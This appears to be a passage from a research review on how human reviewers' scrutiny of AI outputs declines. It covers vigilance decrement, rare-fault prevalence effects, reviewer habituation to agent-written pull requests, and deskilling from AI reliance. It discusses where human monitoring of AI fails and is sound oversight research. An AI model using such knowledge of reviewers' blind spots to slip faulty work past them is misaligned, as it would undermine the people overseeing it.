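People may also dismiss an AI that contradicts them. Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased. The corrective chatbot correctly told one of the students debugging programs that a model was overfitting, meaning that it had learned its training data too closely to cope with new data. The student was convinced that it was not, left the fault in place and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted.

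## Does scrutiny fall over long sessions and months of review?

Scrutiny probably falls over months of review, but nobody has shown that reviewers of AI work become less accurate as a result. As open-source reviewers gain experience with AI agents' code, they approve more of it and comment on it less, though the code may also have improved. In short experiments with AI-generated images and AI-assisted text, people judged about the same way at the end as at the start. Almost no one has studied sessions of several hours. The best-understood threat to the catch rate is the rarity of faults, not tiredness. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of an AI's faults as the AI improves.

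### Four reasons to check less

| Cause | Timescale | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement, a fall in detection of rare events as time spent watching for them grows | Minutes | Steep early drop in the catch rate, then a slower decline |
| Mental fatigue | Hours | Slower or more erratic work that recovers after rest |
| Habituation, a decline in scrutiny after many outputs that mostly turned out fine | Weeks to months | Lighter checking that a night's sleep does not reverse, and that continues if the AI gets worse |
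| Reasonable cut in checking | As long as it takes to learn how reliable the AI is | Lighter checking where errors are rare or cheap, and closer checking again if the AI gets worse |

All four can raise a reviewer's approval rate, so a higher rate alone doesn't show which one is the cause. If someone approves more code at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m. and returns to normal the next morning, fatigue is a plausible cause. If approval keeps rising from month to month, the cause could be habituation or a reasonable response to better code. Distinguishing those two requires knowing how many faults got through.

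### Losing focus within minutes

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, review the research since then and find several competing explanations:

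- Overload theories treat watching as hard work that uses up limited mental resources. They fit experiments in which more demanding tasks led to larger declines.
- Underload theories blame monotony, which lets the mind wander. They fit experiments in which people did better when the task became more varied or engaging.
- The resource-control account holds that mental resources stay constant but people gradually lose control over them, so more of their attention goes to unrelated thoughts.
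- Opportunity-cost models propose that people keep weighing, mostly unconsciously, the benefit of continuing against whatever else they could be doing.

Under these theories, making each decision simpler should help an overloaded reviewer but could make a bored one perform worse. One experiment found a marked decline under both low and high mental load and none under moderate load, but later work has not always reproduced that result.

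Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Some studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite attribute most of the decrement to a shift in criterion, while others also find a loss of sensitivity. Two recent studies linked the decrement to the criterion and to lapses of attention, but not reliably to sensitivity. In review, a shift in criterion would mean that a reviewer late in a session still has doubts about faulty work but lets more of it pass.

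Peter Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that vigilance declines largely because laboratory studies force people to watch something dull. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and military observers show similar declines in realistic conditions. They also warn that the familiar curve is a group average that individuals often do not follow.

### Two hours of reading mammograms

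Some of the strongest evidence against a general vigilance decrement comes from professional review without AI. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts in England read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. Screening detected cancer in 0.82% of the women, so the experts were searching for rare targets. Unlike most laboratory participants, they worked at their own pace, chose when to take breaks and knew that a missed cancer could be fatal.

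When experts read 200 women's mammograms in a row, which takes about two hours at the median speed, the share of cancers they caught did not measurably change. They raised fewer false alarms, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% by the 200th woman. They also sped up, from an average of 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1.

The experts became less inclined to call women back, while their ability to tell cancer from normal cases stayed about the same. This did little harm because they had started out very cautious, so the women they stopped calling back had only minimal signs of cancer. The same shift may do more harm in other settings. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but correct detections also fell by 5%.

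After a break of at least 20 minutes, experts called back more women again, but fewer than at the start of a working day. Detection had not declined, so the extra callbacks were mostly false alarms.

In the intervention arm of the original trial, the two experts who examined each mammogram worked through the cases in opposite orders, so easier cases late in the session cannot explain the results. Detection may have held up because mammogram specialists can take in a lot from a first glance at an image, so a shorter search does less harm, and because they set their own pace. Programmers cannot judge a long code change at a glance, and their employer may not let them set the pace.

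### Time on task with AI outputs

Few researchers have directly measured how time on task affects people who judge AI-generated text, code or images. In the image study by Tan and colleagues, participants were about as accurate on their last five images as on their first five.

This is weak evidence about long sessions. Judging by typical answer times, the 20 images took roughly 18 minutes, less than the half-hour in which Mackworth's observers declined most. Half of the images were synthetic, so participants were not waiting for a rare event. The analysis also excludes the 69 of 205 participants who did not finish, and they may have been the ones who tired most.

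Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tested for fatigue in judgements of text. Across 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges picked which of two opinion pieces was "written by a human". In each pair, one writer had been warned that AI-detection software would check the piece. Judges picked the unwarned writer 45.87% of the time in the first third of their session, 45.74% in the middle third and 46.03% in the last. But they averaged only eight pairs each, and both writers had access to the same chatbot, so most pairs had no right answer. The result shows that the judges' preferences were stable but gives little evidence about their accuracy.

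One small study did find a decline among people comparing pairs of AI responses, a kind of work that produces training data for chatbots. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour when annotators picked the better response, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 with a new method that also records hesitation. Each group had only five annotators, so one careless person could have produced much of the difference.

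Annotators also seem to fall into routines when they label ordinary text. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more became more common, mainly for two annotators, in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

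Longer runs of the same label could mean that the annotators had stopped thinking about each text, but a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. For example, if three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 texts. If one label instead accounts for 60% of the texts and the others for 20% each, the average rises to about 1.8, even if the annotator reads every word.

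### When faults are rare

The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. It can arise even in a reviewer who never tires and always does what seems best.

Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and that approving a faulty output is exactly as bad as rejecting a good one. To make as few errors as possible, the reviewer should reject an output when it is more likely to be faulty than good. Let p be the share of outputs that are faulty, and let x be the reviewer's suspicion, measured from the midpoint between the averages for good and faulty outputs. If both kinds of output produce bell curves of equal width, the odds that an output is faulty are:

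Odds of a fault = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

The odds reach 1 at the best criterion:

Best criterion = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

The reviewer then catches every fault that arouses more suspicion than this. The table shows the results for 1,000 outputs.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Best criterion | Catch rate | Faults caught | Faults missed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 421 | 79 | 79 |
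| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 46 | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 1 | 9 | Fewer than 1 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows. As the AI improves from 10% faulty outputs to 1%, the catch rate falls from about 46% to about 10%. Users are still better off, because 9 faults reach them instead of 54. But review then contributes very little, since it stops only about one of the 10 faults.

This criterion is best only if both kinds of error do equal harm. If a missed fault is 20 times as harmful as a needless rejection, the best criterion at 1% faulty is 0.80. A reviewer using it would catch about 58% of the faults and needlessly reject about 36 of every 1,000 outputs. If the rare faults are dangerous, a reviewer who becomes as lenient as the table suggests is making a serious mistake.

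Real reviewers may do worse than the example. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a model of visual search in which people demand more evidence and stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In code review, stopping sooner would also lower sensitivity, because reviewers can't detect errors in lines they haven't read.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, which shows how large the prevalence effect can be in a labelling task. Some of this may have been a deliberate adjustment to the odds, because the students had learned the share of cancerous cells before each block and received no feedback in the main part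 of the experiment.

Taking a majority vote among seven students made the miss rate at 10% prevalence even higher. If three reviewers each catch a fault with probability c, independently of one another, a majority of them catches it with probability:

c³ + 3c²(1 − c)

A majority vote catches more faults than a single reviewer only if c is above one half, meaning that most reviewers would notice the fault. With the 10% catch rate in the example above, a majority of three would catch only about 3% of the faults.

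### Experiments that varied an AI's accuracy

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested more directly whether people overlook an AI's errors when it makes fewer of them. Participants looked at 120 cloudy images, each showing ten letter-like shapes, and decided whether each image contained a perfect T among the lopsided ones. In the first experiment, people worked without help and found about 74% of the Ts. In the other four experiments, a simulated AI drew a box around any shape it classified as a T. It could err by boxing the wrong shape or by leaving a real T unmarked. The researchers varied its accuracy but kept the share of images with a T roughly the same.

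In Experiment 2, participants' overall accuracy rose from 87% with an AI that was right half the time to 97% with one that was right 95% of the time. But they were significantly worse at noticing a wrong box with the 95% accurate AI than with the 50% accurate one, even though checking a box only meant looking at the shape inside it. The table shows how often participants answered correctly when the AI was wrong, in selected conditions.

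| Experiment and type of AI error | AI 70% accurate | AI 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: wrong boxes | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| 2: unmarked Ts | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| 3: wrong boxes, when all errors were of this type | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| 3: unmarked Ts, when all errors were of this type | 48% | 43% | 37% |
| 3: unmarked Ts, when two-thirds of errors were of this type | 46% | 39% | 26% |
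| 3: wrong boxes, when two-thirds of errors were of this type | 58% | 73% | 89% |
| 4: wrong boxes, no type of image emphasised | 41% | 33% | 55% |
| 5: wrong boxes, warning about all AI errors | 49% | 64% | 63% |

The results from Experiments 2 and 3 mostly fit the prediction, though the decline was not significant when all the errors were of one type. Contrary to the prediction, participants caught significantly more wrong boxes with the more accurate AI when two-thirds of the errors were wrong boxes. In Experiment 5, they also caught fewer wrong boxes with the 70% accurate AI than with the more accurate ones.

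Matzen and colleagues suggest that obvious errors keep people alert, which would fit the brief alertness after a visible failure in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Differences between participants may also matter. Experiment 2 required participants to have a qualification for consistently good work on the recruitment platform, but the later experiments did not. The later participants caught far fewer errors overall, and many seem to have accepted the AI's output without looking closely. If they hardly checked at any level of AI accuracy, their scrutiny could not fall much further.

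Even in Experiment 2, participants missed fewer errors when the AI was more accurate. At 70% accuracy, the AI left 12 Ts unmarked and participants overlooked about four of them. At 90%, it left four unmarked and participants overlooked about two. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that people catch a smaller share of errors when the AI is better, but they don't support the idea that a worse AI would be safer.

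Among people who worked with the 50% accurate AI, those who overestimated its accuracy answered correctly on 67% of the questions it got wrong, while those who estimated its accuracy correctly did so on 85%. Overestimating the AI may have led people to miss its errors, but missing its errors could also have led them to overestimate it.

### Months of reviewing AI-written code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for habituation among people reviewing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that AI coding agents submitted to public GitHub projects over seven months in 2025. Their sample was 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews. The median reviewer contributed 17 reviews.

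| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, early half and late half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approved, first tenth and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested, first tenth and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review, first tenth and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review, first tenth and last tenth | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median wait for a review, early half and late half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

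Approval rates are low because reviewers can also comment without approving the code or requesting changes. They did this in about 61% of reviews in the first tenth and 52% in the last.

Approval rose 6.7 points by one measure and 14.5 by the other, but both describe the same trend. Yu and colleagues got the larger figure by putting each person's reviews in order, dividing them into tenths, pooling the tenths across reviewers and comparing the first tenth with the last. The smaller figure compares the first half with the second, which averages out much of the rise. If approval rose in a straight line, the first and last tenths would be nine steps apart and the averages of the two halves five steps apart. A rise of 14.5 points between the ends would then appear as about 8 points between the halves, close to the observed 6.7.

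Of the 400 reviewers, 52% approved more in their late half, 28% approved less and 20% did not change. The rise was largest for GitHub's Copilot, at 9.1 points, and could have been due to chance for each of the other three agents analysed. But among people who reviewed more than one agent's code, approval rose by 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which suggests that the reviewers changed as well as one product.

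Approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, but reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. It fell further in July, to 22.2%, but that figure comes from only 207 reviews. These are monthly averages, so they do not follow the same individuals over time.

Reviewers may also have been unusually suspicious of AI at first. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) found that programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated than at identical code without the label. The difference was negligible for simple code but reached 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage. If reviewers on GitHub began with the same wariness, approval could have risen partly because it wore off.

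### Why rising approval does not show falling accuracy

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval: reviewers trusted the agents more for good reason, a growing workload pushed them towards approval, or they had become habituated. They favour habituation because comments fell as approval rose. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut back more on comments (correlation −0.56).

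But that correlation could arise without a loss of scrutiny. A reviewer who requests changes has to explain what is wrong, while one who approves may have nothing to add. If the code improved, approval would rise and comments would fall even if everyone read as carefully as before. The longer wait doesn't show whether scrutiny fell either, because it includes the time a change spent in the queue before anyone opened it.

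The study has no data on defects, so it cannot show whether reviewers let more faulty code through. Suppose that at first 30 of every 100 changes are good enough to merge, and that reviewers approve 27 of these and 3 of the 70 faulty ones. Approval is 30%. It could then rise to 37% in two ways:

- The agents improve, so that 38 changes are good enough. Reviewers approve 34 of them and 3 of the 62 faulty ones. Faulty changes make up 8% of what they approve, down from 10%.
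- The agents stay the same and reviewers relax. They approve 27 good changes and 10 faulty ones. Faulty changes now make up 27% of what they approve.

The agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues try to rule out some alternative explanations by showing that the size of the changes hardly varied and that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. However, each reviewer's experience increases with the date, and most reviewers contributed too few reviews to separate the two reliably. Size is also a poor measure of quality, because an agent can get better at writing changes of the same length.

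A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), examined whether habituation shows in the wording of reviewers' comments. It used the same 400 reviewers, so the rise it reports in average approval, from 30.5% to 36.6%, is not an independent replication. Across 10,104 comments, the researchers found no steady decline in any of four standard measures: variety of vocabulary, unpredictability of wording, references to specific code, and whether the comment asked for something to be done. Average comment length also barely changed, from 17.6 words at the start to 17.5 at the end.

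Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were apparently as substantial as before. This fits selective checking at least as well as a general loss of care. Reviewers might skim most changes and still comment properly when they notice something, either because they have become habituated or because they have learned which changes need attention.

The follow-up did find a change with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a comment as a list of numbers. For the average reviewer, the distance between early and late comments was 0.444, compared with 0.330 after randomly shuffling that reviewer's comments. Each person's comments changed in a different direction, and the change may also reflect a shift in what people were reviewing. An embedding-based classifier for recognising late comments scored 0.74 on a standard measure (F1), barely better than the 0.71 from labelling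 every comment "late".

The wording of reviewers' comments also gave no early warning. Approval tended to change before comments became more or less specific, with little sign of the reverse. A team that waits for vague comments before investigating would probably be too late.

### What practitioners say about review fatigue

Many programmers say that reviewing AI-written code exhausts them. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to sort through 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a causal theory from them by hand. In the theory, agents produce code faster than people can review it, so reviewers read less deeply. The heavier load also lowers their motivation, which makes them read less deeply still. One programmer described being "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually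 writing code".

Other practitioners say AI-written code often looks so polished that reviewers check it less carefully. Reviewing it can also be tiring, because nobody can explain why the agent wrote it that way and the reviewer has to work out the intention. Some reviewers respond to inconsistent output by becoming more sceptical and reading every line, so the theory does not predict that scrutiny must fall.

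Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a set of claims for others to test. People who write about review online are often early adopters or sell review tools, and an AI may have written some of the posts. Still, the accounts suggest that fatigue and habituation can reinforce each other, for instance when an overloaded reviewer starts to skim, sees no bad consequences and keeps skimming after the backlog clears.

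The researchers' own GitHub data are more reassuring. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. This could be consistent with the rise in approval, because projects may have reviewed more of the agents' code while individual reviewers became more lenient.

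Agent-written code receives either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether the developer who requested it counts as an independent reviewer. That developer was the only person who examined 40.1% of agent-written changes. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

### When checking less is reasonable

A reviewer who checks a reliable AI as closely as an unreliable one wastes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works out when a full check is worthwhile, using the example of a financial summary with nine figures. Each figure takes 3 minutes to look up, so checking all of them takes 27 minutes. An error that escapes costs 10 hours, or 600 minutes. If a full check finds every error, it pays only when:

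Probability of an error > 27 ÷ 600 = 4.5%

If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, dropping the full check is the right decision, even though reviewers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors. If errors did more harm, the error rate would have to be lower to justify dropping the check.

The calculation is only as accurate as the reviewer's estimate of the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with AI reviewers, not people. When their instructions gave the error rate as 3% although it was really 30%, they made about seven fewer lookups per draft.

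People seem to adjust their checking to the situation. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants described checking more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. But some had reduced their oversight without noticing at the time, and some kept prompting the AI and approving its actions without thinking about the content.

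People may also approve fewer individual steps because they have changed how they review. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. They may have replaced routine approvals with closer attention when it seemed necessary, but this catches only problems that are visible while the agent is running.

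Reviewers usually have to estimate an AI's error rate from the faults they find themselves. A reviewer who catches every fault can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.5% after about 65 consecutive outputs without one. A reviewer who catches only 39% of faults, the share of silent defects that the programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues caught, needs about 170 consecutive outputs in which they find none. A reviewer who overlooks many faults and stops checking closely after 65 such outputs will feel that their trust is justified, and will then find even fewer of the faults that could change their mind.

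## Does relying on AI erode the skill needed to check it?

People who use AI while learning a new skill tend to learn less, at least in short experiments. Whether experienced professionals lose skills they already have is much less certain. After doctors in Poland started using AI on some days, they found fewer precancerous growths on days without it than they had before, but a larger Norwegian trial found no significant change in doctors' unaided detection after a period of AI use. Neither study measured how well doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already require practice.

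### Losing a skill, never learning it and losing track

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in industrial plants, where automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor the system and step in when it fails. Stepping in requires the cognitive skill to diagnose the fault and the manual skill to take control, but operators no longer do the routine work that kept those skills in practice. An experienced operator who could once bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions may, after a long time only monitoring, overshoot and correct repeatedly like a beginner.

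*Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, points out that she assumed people had once done every automated task by hand. Many newer systems were automatic from the start, so their operators never had the skill. Reviewers of AI work can also have lost the skill or never had it, or they can have lost track of what the AI has been doing.

| Problem | Example | What would help |
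|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill (deskilling) | A programmer who used to debug code daily now only approves an agent's fixes | Unaided practice |
| Never acquiring it | A new programmer has always had an agent to find the faults | Training that includes unaided work |
| Losing track of the situation | A skilled programmer doesn't know what the agent changed this morning | A briefing and time to catch up |

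A test without AI, on unfamiliar cases and with enough time, would distinguish the programmer who has lost track from the other two. It would also expose automation bias, because a reviewer who finds faults alone but misses the same ones when the AI approves them has the skill and isn't using it.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls skill that someone already has "stock" and skill they are still developing "formation". Both can apply to the same person, such as a veteran programmer learning an unfamiliar library. Data on AI use at work come mostly from skilled people and do not show who is learning. Controlled experiments mostly study students and novices and do not show long-term effects at work, so there is little direct evidence of how years of AI use affect experts' skills.

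### Two studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

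Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

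In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided examinations compared | 1,443 | 3,274 (of 5,013 in the trial) |
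| What counted as detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 mm or larger |
| When doctors worked unaided | On days without AI, while still using it on others | After they had stopped using AI |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, less experienced 31.9% |
| Unaided detection afterwards | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, less experienced 36.3% |
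| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), less experienced 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors were less likely to find something after using AI.

### Why detection fell in Poland

The Polish decline is unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know the reason for more than a third of the examinations.

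They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) calls this an important gap because inspection time can strongly affect detection.

Detection rates with the AI switched on also suggest a broader change. A randomised trial of the same tool had found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If doctors and patients had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, below the doctors' 28.4% before they had any AI. Patients with fewer adenomas would explain low rates both with and without AI. So would less careful doctors, since the tool can only mark what the camera shows.

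The decline was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, whose smaller drop could be due to chance. Detection fell most at the centres with the highest initial rates, which Budzyń and colleagues note could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This may also explain the women's results. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), so any harm to patients may have been smaller than the main figure suggests.

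Even if AI caused the decline, lack of practice is a doubtful explanation. The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when the AI was off. That would be more a change in effort than a loss of skill, and extra practice might not fix it.

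### What the Norwegian trial can rule out

The Norwegian trial is better evidence about lasting loss of skill, but it has gaps. The experienced doctors did no better with AI (26.7%) than before it (28.3%). Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the tool and not used it effectively, and doctors who never relied on the AI had little reason to lose skill.

The less experienced doctors did benefit, with detection rising to 39.5% while they used AI. But they were still learning, and their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

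Pedersen and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 5-point rise, not a small fall. For the experienced doctors, the raw counts give a change of −1.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4.9 to 2.7. That interval is hard to reconcile with a lasting 6-point loss, but it is compatible with a loss of 3 or 4 points. The difference between the two studies' odds ratios for experienced doctors might also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 on a rough comparison).

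Timing could also explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, averaging over the whole final phase could have hidden a short dip in performance at its start. Such a dip would still matter for a reviewer who works unaided only when the AI breaks down.

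The two studies therefore make a large and lasting loss after months of AI use unlikely, at least for doctors like these. They do not show whether a temporary loss occurs. Another observational study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection over three years, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on it, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a wider review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

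Much longer reliance may have clearer effects. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Learning less with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested what happens when programmers learn something new with AI. They randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the developers had used before. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

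The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. Either way, the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

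The largest gap was on debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to review, which asked participants to find and explain errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, which probably taught them what errors in Trio look like. Shen and Tamkin had not planned the debugging comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall score.

Nobody knew Trio at the start, so the experiment measured how well participants learned it. It provides little evidence on whether developers who already know a library would forget it. Participants also took the quiz right after the tasks, so the gap might have narrowed or widened with more time.

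How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
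| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people who relied on the AI for checking learned least and took longest. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the AI. Those who were struggling may have asked for more help with debugging, and those with a better grasp of programming may have asked more about concepts.

Participants seem to have had some sense of the difference, since the group without AI reported learning more. But Shen and Tamkin did not ask them to predict their quiz scores, so the experiment does not show whether either group was overconfident.

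### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in which a total of 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading questions, some with help from GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty.

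| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences were significant except the skip rates in Experiment 2.

Experiment 1 probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. After all exclusions, 97% of the AI group remained but only 74% of the control group, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. Experiment 2 replaced this rule with a test before anyone had access to AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

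Participants probably did not forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just practised on similar problems, while many people in the AI group had not. Some of the gap also came from people giving up on problems. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for about half of the gap in each experiment.

In Experiment 2, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so motivation could explain part of the difference.

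Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over months. The participants were also solving problems, not reviewing someone else's solutions, but a reviewer who gives up sooner may approve doubtful work and catch fewer errors. They also suggest that people who never work alone do not learn what they are capable of. That would harm calibration as well as skill, but the study did not measure confidence.

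### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

An organisation might let its reviewers' skills decline even if it fully understood the consequences. Gan and Gan (2026) show how this could happen using a mathematical model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. In the model, an organisation uses both people and an automated checker to find errors, and the checker is sometimes unavailable. In each period, the organisation decides how much to spend on practice and training.

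The model adds up evidence from three sources, measured in units of sensitivity squared:

d′² = 0.25 + K + C

The 0.25 is what people without special training can detect, K is the reviewers' skill and C is the checker's contribution, which falls to zero when it fails. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work, they catch this share of errors:

Catch rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

The function Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion below it, so Φ(0) is 50%.

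Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty. The table shows the effect of raising reviewers' skill from K = 1 to K = 2 with the weakest and strongest of Gan and Gan's three checkers.

| Checker | Catch rate at K = 1 | Catch rate at K = 2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (C = 0) | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| Weak (C = 2.25) | 59% | 68% | 9 points |
| Strong (C = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

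When the strong checker is working, training reviewers hardly improves results. Training would help a great deal if the checker failed, but in the model a working checker has only a 3% chance of being unavailable in the next period. The organisation therefore spends less on training. Reviewers lose 15% of their existing skill each period, so with less training their skill settles at a lower level.

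| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Catch rate while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

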